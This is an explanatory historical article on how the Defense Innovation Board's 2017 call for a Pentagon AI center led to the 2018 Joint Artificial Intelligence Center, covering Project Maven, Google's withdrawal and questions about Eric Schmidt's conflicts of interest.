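# The Defense Innovation Board's call for a Pentagon AI center and the founding of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

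## What the Defense Innovation Board recommended, and why

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the US Department of Defense (DoD) office that tried from 2018 to 2022 to speed up and coordinate the military's use of artificial intelligence. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan founded it by a memorandum of June 27, 2018, and Nextgov's *Pentagon Sets Big Goals for Its New AI Center* (2018) describes it as the hub for all AI projects above $15 million. An outside panel, the Defense Innovation Board, had already asked for a department-wide AI center. The panel's chairman, Eric Schmidt, was also executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. GovAI's *JAIC*, an early account, describes the new office as carrying out the board's idea. How accurate that is depends first on what the board proposed.

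### The board and its powers

Bandler, Tsui and Burke (2019), in *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon*, trace the board to Ash Carter's worry that the Pentagon's information technology was falling behind. Carter, President Obama's last Secretary of Defense, announced the panel on March 2, 2016. The department already had several advisory boards, but Carter told reporters from Defense News (2016) and elsewhere that none of them dealt with innovation as such. Carter (2016), in *Secretary of Defense Speech*, later explained that the Defense Science Board had expertise in weapons research, the Defense Policy Board in foreign and defense policy, and the Defense Business Board in running a large enterprise. The new board would bring in methods that had worked outside the military. The original announcement, CHIPS's *DoD Announces Plans to Establish a Defense Innovation Advisory Board*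 (2016), listed rapid prototyping, data analysis and cloud applications as typical subjects, and ruled out any discussion of military operations or strategy.

Carter and Schmidt picked the members together. By its first public meeting, on October 5, 2016, the board had fifteen members (Pellerin, 2016, *Defense Innovation Board Makes Interim Recommendations*). Besides Schmidt, those from technology companies were Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Marne Levine of Instagram, Milo Medin of Google Capital and the computer theorist Danny Hillis. J. Michael McQuade ran science and technology at United Technologies, a large defense contractor. Eric Lander headed the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center, and Adam Grant, Richard Murray and Cass Sunstein were professors. The others were Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the nonprofit Code for America, Walter Isaacson of the Aspen Institute,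 the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and William McRaven, a retired admiral and the only member who knew the Pentagon from the inside. Many had received formal certification only days before the meeting, according to FedScoop's *Board calls for Pentagon chief innovation officer position*. Bezos never took up his seat. Bandler and colleagues found that he had not completed the background check for a security clearance, and that officials canceled his swearing-in in August 2017, a few hours before it was due.

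The board was a federal advisory committee, so it could only give advice. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the President or a federal officer decides what to do about such a committee's recommendations. Under the Defense Innovation Advisory Board's *Charter* (2016), the board reported to the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary of Defense, "who may act upon" its advice or ignore it. Members served without pay and had to keep their advice free of conflicts of interest, a condition that Schmidt's post at Alphabet would later put under strain. The secretary could also let the board lapse after two years. "We continue at the discretion of the secretary", Schmidt told reporters in January 2017, as quoted by Ferdinando (2017) in *Advisory Board Approves 11 DoD Innovation Recommendations*.

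The members did have access, and soon a proper staff. The first charter provided for one full-time employee and about $600,000 a year. The Defense Innovation Board's amended *Charter* (2016), dated December 9, raised that to seven employees and $1.5 million, and dropped the word "Advisory" from the board's name. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) points out that the board met in public, unlike the Defense Science Board. Anyone can therefore read its minutes and proposals. The board lasted a decade, until the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since 2025, announced that the two boards would merge.

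An order for a department-wide AI office therefore had to come from the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary, the second-ranking official. In the fall of 2016 these were Carter and Robert Work; by June 2018 they were James Mattis and Shanahan. Below them, the Army, Navy and Air Force each had laboratories. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for long-range research, the Strategic Capabilities Office looked for new uses for existing weapons, and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), which Carter had opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, did business with start-ups. A new center would have to fit in alongside these organizations. The JAIC would first report to the Chief Information Officer, who runs the department's information technology and had no part in the board's AI proposal.

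### The Third Offset

Pentagon strategists use the word "offset" for a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's other strengths. The first offset relied on nuclear weapons. According to The Cipher Brief, President Eisenhower relied on technology in the 1950s to avoid having to match the Warsaw Pact man for man. The second relied on precision-guided munitions and stealth aircraft. By the 2010s rival powers had guided weapons too, and the Third Offset Strategy was the department's search for the next lead. CSIS's *Assessing the Third Offset Strategy* (2016) defines it as an initiative to identify the concepts and capabilities that would keep the US military superior.

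Its main advocate was Deputy Secretary Work, whom a host at Brookings (2016) introduced as "really the father" of the concept. In November 2015, as Pellerin (2015) reported, Work said that the big idea of the moment was human-machine collaboration and combat teaming, and traced it to two earlier efforts, including a Defense Science Board study on autonomy. So the department's second-ranking official had put AI near the middle of his plans some months before the Defense Innovation Board existed, partly on the advice of a different board. Schmidt's panel added a proposal for an organization to go with the strategy, but it cannot be credited with persuading the Pentagon that AI was important.

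In his speech of October 28, 2016, Carter said that nobody yet knew which technology would provide the next offset, that people had recognized the earlier ones only after the fact, and that the department was therefore seeding many fields at once. The board was bolder, writing that AI "without exaggeration" put the department in the situation it had faced with nuclear weapons and then with precision munitions and stealth. The Defense Innovation Board's *Fact Sheet on Recommendations for the Public Meeting on January 9, 2017* (2017) makes the same comparison in one line. This was a strategic argument, although the board had been instructed to stay out of military strategy.

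The board made two arguments, and they are not equally good. The first was that a country that falls behind in AI could lose its military edge altogether. The board supported this forecast with a list of possible uses and with the speed of progress in private companies. The second was that the government should build a special institution for AI, as it had for nuclear weapons. But the government had led the nuclear work, whereas companies and universities were leading in AI, as the board knew and as Carter had said of technology in general. A new laboratory would not by itself put the Pentagon ahead. The nuclear comparison is a decent argument for giving AI money and attention but a much weaker one for any particular kind of organization, which may be why the board was so flexible about the form.

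### What Recommendation 5 asked for

The AI proposal is the fifth of twelve in the Defense Innovation Board's *Recommendations* and runs just under three pages. It covers AI, defined broadly as computer systems that do tasks once thought to need human reasoning, and machine learning, in which a computer extracts knowledge from large data sets without explicit programming. The board expected effects on intelligence and surveillance, targeting, cyber defense and unmanned vehicles, but also on housing assignments, training, logistics and war-gaming. McQuade had likewise said in October that the Pentagon should think about supply chains as well as combat.

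The board wanted "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" to advance applied research. The center would coordinate this research across the department, keep in touch with company and university laboratories, and teach the rest of the Pentagon what advances in AI meant for defense. Later in its recommendation, the board added experimentation, deployment and the analysis of competitors' capabilities to the center's job.

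The board thought the center's success would depend on hiring and keeping the best specialists, or at least having access to them, but it did not specify how to do this. The omission mattered because the department already had more than 600 vacant information-technology jobs, according to McQuade, who told the January meeting that outdated computing was partly to blame. Recommendation 2 separately called for a military career track for computer scientists, but that would take years to produce anyone.

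The department could attract outsiders with its data, which no company or university could get elsewhere and which the board thought immensely valuable, commercially or intellectually. The board wanted the center to give outside researchers selective access to some of it, provided that the data stayed secure and everyone respected intellectual property. But Schmidt told the same January meeting that the military had no central place for its data, and that many organizations hid their data, lost it or did not know they had it. The members also discussed a twelfth recommendation that day, about a repository for all the data, but did not vote on it.

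The board then suggested three functions for the center:

- It would consolidate the management of the AI work already under way and make that work more visible, while supporting exploratory research through prize contests and exchanges with companies and universities.
- It would build up rapid prototyping and experimentation. Here the armed services "should take leading roles", with the center as a broker between them, the laboratories and industry, and as a "nerve center" that passed projects to the services for use in the field.
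- It would take part in a larger share of the acquisition process, the Pentagon's notoriously slow system for developing and buying equipment, so that troops received upgrades as well as prototypes. This would require the waivers and exemptions that the board wanted officials to use more often under Recommendation 6.

The third function is the most ambitious. Many offices can build a prototype, but as the board noted, keeping it in service takes training, maintenance, money and doctrine. None of the center's three functions concerned safety or ethics. The board raised ethics only in its background notes, where it mentioned public fears of "killer robots" and named OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, and the Partnership on AI, an industry group, as worth studying.

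The board suggested modeling the center on the National Nuclear Security Administration's nuclear weapons laboratories, which are large, permanent sites with thousands of staff. It added that "brick and mortar" centers were not the only option, since many of the most significant advances were coming from open-source forums and virtual research networks.

### "Institute", "center of excellence" or "center"

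The final text of the proposal calls for "a DoD center for studying artificial intelligence and machine learning". It does not use the phrase "center of excellence", which people often attach to the proposal. The official list of October 5, 2016, as Pellerin reported it, called for "an institute for studying" the two fields, which FedScoop rendered as "an institute or center of excellence". Federal Times (2016) used "center of excellence" alone in its account of McQuade's presentation, and added that it was not yet clear whether the center would be a national laboratory or an institute. Three weeks later, Carter spoke of a "virtual center of excellence" instead of a new brick-and-mortar institution.

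Between October and January, the board changed its "institute" to a "center" and said it did not insist on brick and mortar, the same words Carter had used. The members seem to have scaled back their proposal to fit what he had already said he would do. No document shows this directly, and they may have reached the same view on their own.

### The vote of January 9, 2017

The board met at the Pentagon eleven days before the change of administration. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017), ten voting members attended and got through eleven recommendations and the discussion of the twelfth in an hour and a half. Federal News Network reported that Schmidt opened by asking how the board could make sure its recommendations "actually happen".

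Lander made the case for Recommendation 5. He argued that military superiority had once depended on nuclear weapons and was coming to depend on the ability to use huge amounts of data quickly, for instance against swarms of drones. He compared not building deep expertise in AI to not building it in nuclear weapons from the 1930s on. (The Department of Defense did not exist in the 1930s; the board's fact sheet gives the date as the 1940s.) He also said that on their visits, board members had kept meeting people doing work that machines could do better, such as recognizing things in images. He wanted to free those people for what humans are good at, without cutting jobs.

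On this second point, Schmidt said the board had seen many soldiers and airmen busy watching things, and that computers are better at watching and raising an alert. He said a military scientist had told him about the errors human watchers make, but he could not remember the rate. Schmidt had also seen such work himself. Bandler and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the trip, describe his 2016 visit to the drone operations center at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where dozens of people sat monitoring video feeds and one of the visitors remarked that software could do most of the work.

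Commercial developers had built the machines that beat the best players at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Tyson thought it dangerous for the world's strongest military to neglect such technology while others advanced. He also expected computers to become partners that offer advice and predictions, with humans and machines together doing better than either alone. Work had been making a similar argument since 2015.

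The minutes record no opposing argument. Schmidt put Recommendations 4, 5, 6 and 7 to a single vote, and all four passed unanimously, so there was no separate tally for the AI center. The package also included security reviews of weapons software, acquisition waivers and more money for offices such as DARPA. No member present objected strongly enough to vote against the package.

### What the board left open

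Recommendation 1 called for a Chief Innovation Officer to coordinate new ideas across the department, and the board spent most of a page on where to place this person in the organization. Someone who reported directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have influence and a budget but would need Senate confirmation, which could stall the whole reform. An adviser on a fixed term could start at once but might have too little support to change anything. The board leaned toward the first option.

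The board included no such discussion for the AI center. On its budget, the board wrote only that the center should be "well-resourced", without giving a sum or indicating which existing program might have to pay. It did not say which official the center would report to or how senior its head should be. The most awkward omission concerns authority over the services' own projects. The center's first function was to consolidate the management of existing work, which requires the power to redirect or stop a project that the Army or Navy is paying for. Its second was to act as a broker, which requires only the services' goodwill. The board did not say which function should prevail if a service refused to cooperate.

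During the debate on the Chief Innovation Officer recommendation, board member Pahlka warned that such officers in state and local government achieve little unless they have a budget and the authority to change how things work. The board approved that recommendation by nine votes to one. As far as the minutes show, nobody raised the same concern about the AI center.

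## From recommendation to order, October 2016 to June 2018

In a speech on October 28, 2016, before the board had voted, Carter said the department would carry out three of the board's interim ideas, including investing more in machine learning. The "virtual center of excellence" he announced was in practice a prize program, in which the department would set very ambitious goals and reward the academic and private researchers who reached them. Carter had asked DIUx to try this out with a first contest on computer vision and machine learning. Federal News Network remarked that he offered few specifics. Such a program needs prize money and judges, but it would have no authority over the Army's or Navy's AI projects and no means of putting the winning ideas into use.

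Accounts differ on whether Carter accepted the board's proposal. After the vote of January 9, 2017, Ferdinando reported, the board's executive director, Joshua Marcuse, said that Carter had formally accepted a DoD center for AI and machine learning in October and that the secretary's staff had begun to work out how to implement it. But the Washington Examiner's *Carter creates new chief innovation officer at the Pentagon*, an account of Carter's October speech, lists an AI institute among the recommendations that the department had not yet acted on. Carter's own words fit the newspaper's version better, since he spoke of a prize program and the board wanted an organization. He was also about to leave office, and his successor was free to drop the idea.

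### A year without a center

Mattis became Secretary of Defense on January 20, 2017, and Work stayed on as deputy until July. In April Work started Project Maven, a team with the single task of applying AI to drone video. It was the first new AI organization under Mattis.

The board meanwhile returned to the department's data, a subject it had left unfinished in January. On July 12, at DIUx's headquarters in Mountain View, California, McQuade presented the twelfth recommendation. According to the board's minutes, he tied it to three that the members had already approved, including the one on AI. Medin explained the connection to AI by saying that whenever a fighter plane or destroyer comes back and nobody extracts the data it has collected, the department permanently loses that training material.

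Schmidt asked whether the real problem was that data sat in silos, and where the recommendation addressed that. Murray answered that one could begin by connecting silos within a single service, such as those with logistics data, and that the eventual aim was to combine data across the department. McQuade added that authorized people should be able to get at the data wherever it was, which would ultimately require a cloud service, and that nobody meant to put everything on one machine in a vault. He also wanted the department to keep data before it knew what the data was for. The eight members taking part approved the recommendation unanimously, and Schmidt again left the choice of organization to the department.

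In Recommendation 5, the board had treated data mainly as a way to attract outside researchers, but it now held that the department had to organize its data for its own use. In the written version (Defense Innovation Board, 2017), the board also still called for an AI center to be established. At the July meeting, McQuade also wanted the board's science and technology subcommittee to look into autonomous decision-making, including its implications for ethics and the chain of command.

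Later that month the Chinese government published a national plan for AI. On November 1 Schmidt told a conference at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that under the plan China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Schmidt (2017), in *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, compared the situation to the launch of Sputnik and complained that the United States had no national strategy. Garamone (2017), in *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says*, reported for the Pentagon's news service that Schmidt considered catching up in AI the most important of the board's recommendations, but in the transcript he calls the military's lag one of the board's most important points.

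As a remedy, he proposed "the equivalent of an AI institute", again modeled on the nuclear laboratories, which physicists had run because the physics was so difficult. He also favored partnerships with universities, either in a building next to a campus or through funding for open, unclassified research.

Schmidt told the audience that the department's leaders, under Carter and now under Mattis, all understood the importance of AI but could not act collectively. This may well be why nothing had happened, though Schmidt had a stake in the matter because the delayed proposal was his. It may also have mattered that the obvious sponsor was not yet in office. Congress had created the post of Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to lead on new technology, but its first holder, the former NASA head Michael Griffin, did not start until February 2018.

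### The "joint office" of April 2018

Mattis spoke of a central AI office on April 12, 2018, when Representative Seth Moulton asked him who was responsible for AI research in the US bureaucracy. Moulton had told him that China meant to match American AI by 2020 and surpass it by 2030. Mattis named Griffin and added that the department was looking at "a joint office where we would concentrate all of the DOD's efforts", according to the transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives. He said this was because a number of AI efforts were already under way. He did not mention the board in his answer.

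The next day Griffin named the project the "Joint Artificial Intelligence Office". According to FedScoop's *Pentagon launching joint office focused on artificial intelligence* (2018), he was still working out how to create it, where to put it, who should lead it and who would take part. He planned similar offices for other technologies, such as hypersonic weapons, and promised that they would not resemble the joint program office for the F-35 fighter, which was late and over budget.

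Griffin and Schmidt appeared together before the House Armed Services Committee on April 17. According to the committee's hearing record, *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019), Griffin said that the board had recommended an AI center, Schmidt had emphasized the need for one, and Mattis had affirmed that the department would establish it. Griffin believed that it came "under my area". He had also heard that the department had 592 separate AI-related projects, though he could not verify the number, and he wanted to bring some focus to them. A day later, as Defense News reported, he added that not all 592 made sense as part of a center. He said small projects that were nearly finished should go on to prototyping without being held up by the larger effort.

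The figure of 592 projects, soon rounded to 600, became a common way to describe the center's task, but it is a poor measure of the problem. According to Defense News, the department was counting any project that included some form of AI, and the total does not show how many projects duplicated one another.

Schmidt told the committee that, of all the board's proposals, the AI center seemed to have "the greatest traction". It was under review, and he suspected it would happen. Representative Rick Larsen then raised the weak point in the nuclear comparison, which was that private companies led in AI, and asked whether the government could invest enough to make a difference. Schmidt answered that military research money had started many of the industries he had worked in, and that a center would put more money into hard problems. Griffin answered more narrowly that the department wanted AI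 for defense problems, not commercial ones, and that he believed industry specialists would find those problems attractive. Larsen still wanted a better answer. Griffin's argument is sounder than Schmidt's, but it supports building a center to apply AI much more than building one to study it.

### How Schmidt's proposal had changed

In his written testimony, *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt (2018) also described a center for applying AI. He wrote that the board had proposed it 18 months earlier to coordinate AI centrally and to provide the services with expertise and "enablers", the shared resources that projects depend on. The services would lead the projects themselves and build AI into programs they already had. The center would focus on operational problems that existing commercial technology could solve with modest changes, and would not disturb the work of DARPA and the service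 laboratories.

Recommendation 5 had already given the services the leading role. But in Schmidt's statement, the research would stay with others, and the nuclear weapons laboratories were no longer the model. He presented this as what the board had proposed all along.

It is unclear in what role Schmidt proposed the center. He opened his statement by saying that he was testifying in his personal capacity, not as chairman of the board. But the committee's chairman, Mac Thornberry, introduced him as appearing only in his capacity with the board, and Schmidt told Larsen that "my group" was proposing the center. The board's approved text was still Recommendation 5.

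Mattis had spoken of a central office five days before the hearing, so that idea did not come from Schmidt's statement. But the statement may have influenced the center's design, which was still open. On April 18 Griffin was still asking who should lead the center and which projects it should take on. The order that Shanahan signed ten weeks later closely resembles Schmidt's statement, with shared tools and expertise in the center and most projects left to the services. Schmidt may instead have been describing what he had heard from the department's leaders, since he knew that the plan was under review and told the committee that the board had very good working relationships with them. The board and the department could also both have learned from Maven, which Schmidt called the department's most successful effort to deliver AI so far.

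Schmidt asked several times for a center run jointly with one or more universities, but Shanahan's order contains only a general instruction to work with academics. The department had not already taken up the idea of a joint center, and Schmidt did not get one. This makes it a little more likely that the rest of his statement reflected thinking already common in the Pentagon, but no document shows whether it did.

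### The order of June 27, 2018

Patrick Shanahan had succeeded Work as Deputy Secretary in July 2017. His memorandum, printed in full in Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), opens with a call for boldness in using AI, combined with a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety". The board had set no such condition in Recommendation 5. Google was withdrawing from Maven at the time after protests by its employees, and Breaking Defense read the sentence as a response to that debate.

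The JAIC's overall goal, according to the memorandum quoted by the law firm Covington (2018), was to speed up the delivery of AI to its users, increase the effect of AI across the department and synchronize existing work. In Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018), a spokeswoman said that teams throughout the department would be able to deliver new capabilities quickly and experiment with new ways of operating, in both business functions and military missions. Military Times called the center a hub for AI research, but neither statement of its goals includes research.

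By the end of June, Shanahan had given the job of setting up the center to the Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy. MeriTalk noted that the center's director would report to Deasy. Griffin had expected to run the center himself, and at the April hearing he had mentioned that a new CIO would be arriving from the financial industry. Under the order, Griffin would "continue to promote" new AI technologies, systems and concepts, but he had no specified role in the JAIC. Larry Lewis, who directed the AI center at CNA, a research organization that works for the US military, told Breaking Defense that Griffin's role was not yet clear.

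One can only infer why Shanahan chose Deasy. Griffin had told the committee that his post gave him little authority to direct anything and mainly "the power to persuade", and his first priority was hypersonic weapons. In *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, Deasy (2018) described himself as the secretary's principal adviser on matters including information technology, cybersecurity and communications. His office was a sensible place for a center that was to get existing software running on the department's systems, though it would have been an odd one for the research center the board had asked for.

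Deasy had 30 days to consult the services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct military operations) and other parts of the department. He then had to submit a list of National Mission Initiatives, the large AI projects that the JAIC would run itself for several parts of the military. Work on these was to begin within 90 days, by late September. Shanahan had already chosen the first, Project Maven.

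The services and agencies had to "coordinate" with the CIO on every other AI initiative that cost more than $15 million a year, a threshold that the department would review annually. They kept authority over their smaller projects. Breaking Defense wrote that the center would oversee almost all of the department's AI efforts, and Futurism wrote that it would house all 600 or so projects. Both exaggerated. Neither reported how many projects cost more than $15 million, and a duty to coordinate with an office is weaker than a duty to get its approval. Lewis called the arrangement "not an overly centralized process". Like the board's proposal, it did not specify what should happen if a service refused to cooperate.

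In return the services would get a common set of standards, tools, shared data, reusable technology, processes and expertise. Lewis pointed out that the department did not keep all the data its surveillance systems collected, and much of what it kept was in formats that machine learning could not easily use. On this point the order is closer to the board's July 2017 data recommendation than to its original proposal for a center.

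| | Recommendation 5 (January 2017) | Order of June 27, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance applied research, with prototyping and deployment as further tasks | Deliver AI faster, extend its use and coordinate existing work |
| Form | A center like the nuclear weapons laboratories, or a virtual network | An office under the Chief Information Officer |
| Authority | Consolidate the management of existing projects, but also act as a broker | Run the National Mission Initiatives; services coordinate on projects above $15 million a year |
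| University ties | Contact with university laboratories, exchanges and prize contests | Coordination with academics, along with industry and allies |
| Data | Selective access for outside researchers | Shared data for the whole department |

Shanahan wanted some projects to start with money from fiscal year 2018, which had only three months left. According to Breaking Defense, the department might need Congress's approval to move the 2018 funds, and the 2019 money would require a change to spending bills already before Congress. Work called the initial funding "quite modest". Futurism reported a far larger estimate of $1.7 billion over six years, or about $280 million a year on average, from a request that the department had sent to Congress in June. Work may still have been right if the department planned to spend little at first and more later. Congress had not yet approved the $1.7 billion.

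### Why the order came in 2018

Work also told Breaking Defense that the board had recommended an AI "Center of Excellence" nearly a year and a half earlier, and that he wished the department had not taken so long. He is a good source on how officials received the proposal in early 2017, but a weaker one on the order itself, because he had left the Pentagon almost a year before Shanahan signed it. Work was Deputy Secretary for the first six months of the delay and could have signed such an order himself, but he signed the one for Maven instead.

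Griffin's testimony is better evidence of the board's influence. He was in charge of planning the center in April 2018, and when Stefanik asked him what the department was doing about AI, he began with the board's recommendation. So the people working on the center knew that the board had asked for it, though they might have acted without the recommendation.

Work gave a second reason in the same statement, calling the JAIC a first step in responding to the plans of China and, to a lesser extent, Russia to dominate AI. China published its plan six months after the board's vote and nine months before Mattis spoke of a joint office. Moulton quoted the plan's target dates in his question. Competition with China helps explain why a proposal that had made little progress in 2017 became urgent in 2018. But the department could also have responded with a laboratory, more money for DARPA or several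 more projects like Maven, so the competition does not explain why it chose a coordinating office.

The department's own National Defense Strategy of January 2018 also called for modernization in roughly ten areas, including AI, and Griffin said it gave him his "marching orders". The JAIC's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2019), who is not related to Patrick Shanahan, cited it at the start of his testimony to the Senate. The department added its first AI strategy as an annex, which went to Congress in June 2018, the month of the order, and Covington describes the JAIC as the main body responsible for carrying out the AI strategy. The need for an office to do this explains the timing rather well. The board had some part in this too, because Medin had announced in July 2017 that it would advise on the National Defense Strategy, at least about software and war games.

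In section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, Congress required the secretary to establish activities to coordinate the development of AI and its move into operational use, and to put a senior official in charge of the coordination. This was very close to the JAIC's purpose, but the law cannot have been the reason for the order, because President Trump signed it on August 13, 2018, nearly seven weeks after Shanahan's memorandum. Shanahan may have wanted to act before Congress told him to, as the bill was already on its way in the spring. There is more modest evidence of earlier pressure from Congress. FedScoop reported that in April Griffin's team was preparing a report on the planned office because Congress had asked for one.

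## Project Maven, Google and the new center

Project Maven had been running for fourteen months when Patrick Shanahan signed the order for the JAIC. Work had set it up on April 26, 2017, with a two-page memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that "numerous studies" had shown the need to make better use of AI and machine learning. He did not name the studies or mention the Defense Innovation Board, which had voted for an AI center less than four months earlier.

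### What Work ordered

Maven's first task was to automate part of the work of analysts who watched drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. Detection software learns from examples, so the team had to organize people to label objects in existing footage. The team would then write, buy or adapt algorithms to find and classify objects in the video and alert an analyst. It also had to find enough computing power and fit the software into systems the military already used, working in 90-day sprints.

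The Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence oversaw the team, but it reported directly to Work every month. Work wanted the first report within five days. He also told the team to consolidate all existing AI projects in defense intelligence. The board had wanted its center to do much the same for the whole department, but Work gave the job to a small team that covered only intelligence and had his backing as the department's second-ranking official.

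The idea came from inside the Pentagon, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using AI on drone video, and Work asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model could do little more than put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, but it impressed Work. Cukor ran the project day to day until late 2021, under a director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan.

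### Early results

Work wanted Maven's software in the field by the end of 2017, and the team got it to Somalia in time. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia because a failure there would upset few people and someone on the team knew a commander. The software examined each frame of video separately, so its markers flickered on and off, and it marked far too much. The analysts soon stopped using it. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson said that early algorithms mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus. Some of the models had originally learned to recognize wedding cakes and bridal veils.

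The team then sent out a specialist in drone analysis, who worked alongside the analysts and persuaded them to try again. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Another time, the software quickly detected a farmer crossing a field that US forces were about to strike. The humans took about 40 seconds to notice the farmer, but they called off the strike in time.

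These stories are weak evidence of how well the software worked in general. Kraus reports that more than half of its early detections were wrong. Maven nevertheless spread to more than 60 sites in 2018. That April, Schmidt told Congress that Maven was the department's most successful effort to deliver AI. He was probably right about delivery, since few other projects had given troops any AI at all, but it was much too early to call the AI itself a success.

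### Google's withdrawal

Cukor wanted Google more than any other company. He first tried DeepMind, Google's best-known AI laboratory, but got no reply, according to Manson's interview with Hendrix. He then tried Google Brain, another of its research groups, and made no headway. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, finally agreed to supply detection algorithms. Cukor hoped it would also supply a sort of Google Earth for war, with intelligence displayed on a digital map.

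Bandler and colleagues describe the contract as a $17 million subcontract, while Breaking Defense reported an initial value of $9 million that Google expected to grow to $15 million and ultimately to $250 million.

In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the project, fearing that their software would help the military choose targets for lethal strikes. About a dozen resigned, according to The American Prospect. In June, Google's executives announced that the company would not renew the contract, The Intercept (2018) reported. Work replied to the critics that Maven could save lives, for instance by preventing strikes that would kill bystanders. According to FedScoop, Lieutenant General Shanahan later insisted that it had never been "a weapons project" and was meant only to detect objects from above.

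The employees had the stronger argument. Work's memo describes only intelligence work, but Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from the 2026 book, that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. Much of this evidence comes from interviews years later, when Maven was best known for targeting, and some of those involved may exaggerate how much they planned in 2017. Still, the assurances officials gave in 2018 were at best incomplete.

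After Google's decision, its algorithms still supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Google also promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise less than seven years later. Its employees appeared to have little leverage left by the time it signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon in 2026, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

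Military Times suggested in June 2018 that the Pentagon might be moving Maven to the JAIC to keep the project going without Google. That is possible, but Google's withdrawal cannot explain why the center was created, since Mattis had spoken of a joint AI office about two months before Google's announcement.

### Schmidt's two positions

Schmidt had stepped down as Alphabet's executive chairman in December 2017, but he was still a director and technical adviser when he praised Maven to Congress on April 17, 2018. In his written statement, he disclosed his seat on Alphabet's board but did not mention that Google worked on Maven. The press had already reported Google's role, and at the hearing Representative Elise Stefanik asked him about the employees' concerns. According to the House Armed Services Committee's record, he replied that because of his two roles he had been "deliberately kept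 out of the particulars" and could not answer any questions about Maven.

Schmidt later said in Defense One's *Eric Schmidt Didn't Know That Google Was Working the Pentagon's AI Project* (2018) that he had learned of Google's part in Maven from the press. By his account, Google and the Pentagon had agreed early on that nobody could brief him on their business with each other, and they screened his emails and other communications. He could therefore praise Maven as a whole, which he knew about through the board, and decline to discuss Google's part in it without contradicting himself.

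The rule kept information from Schmidt but did not address his financial interest. Two years later, he still held $5.3 billion of Alphabet shares. A shareholder stands to gain if the Pentagon buys more AI and cloud computing, even without knowing about any particular contract, and Schmidt was recommending both. In the same written statement, he called for cloud computing across the whole department. Google was then preparing a bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Schmidt told Defense One that he had first heard the contract's name the day before, when somebody mentioned it by accident.

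It is harder to establish whether Schmidt had anything to do with Maven's creation or Google's contract. Bandler and colleagues point out that Google won the contract a little more than a year after he visited the drone center at Creech, and that its software was to do the same kind of task he had seen people doing there. The timing suggests a connection, but Cukor's proposal and the demonstration for Work can explain Maven without Schmidt's involvement.

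In The New York Times' *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’* (2020), Schmidt said he had encouraged the Pentagon to pursue Maven but had played no part in its selection of Google. The article does not give a date for this encouragement or name the officials who received it, and no published document shows how much influence it had. Cukor's difficulties support Schmidt's denial. If Schmidt, then Alphabet's chairman, had been arranging the contract, Cukor would probably not have had to go through two Google laboratories before reaching the cloud division.

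Some officials objected to Schmidt's position at the time. According to Bandler and colleagues, Roma Laster, the Pentagon employee responsible for making sure the board followed ethics rules, recorded as a "point of concern" that Schmidt had asked a briefer which company provided the cloud service for a data project. When he heard it was Amazon, he asked whether they had considered others. Laster also worried about letting the members travel and ask questions freely, because three worked directly or indirectly for Google and two for United Technologies. Schmidt threatened to complain to Mattis, according to a grievance Laster later filed, and a superior told Laster never to speak to Schmidt again. The department took Laster off the board's staff in November 2017 and denied the grievance.

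The Pentagon told the reporters that Schmidt had the same access under Mattis as under Carter. Mattis's former press secretary said that every member had full access because Mattis insisted on it. Schmidt told The New York Times that he had followed the rules, and Marcuse, the board's former executive director, called him "scrupulous and diligent" about conflicts of interest. Marcuse was working at Google by then, which weakens his testimony. Laster's published complaints are about cloud services and access to officials. They do not show that Schmidt steered Maven to Google or that he proposed the AI center for Google's benefit.

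Court-ordered records have not settled the matter either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued for the records of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a separate panel that Schmidt helped lead from 2018. A judge ruled in EPIC's favor in December 2019. The commission had released hundreds of pages by May 2020, but most did not involve Schmidt or his businesses. According to EPIC, the government withheld all 38 pages of his financial disclosure. Even a full release would mainly have concerned the commission, which did not exist when Google joined Maven.

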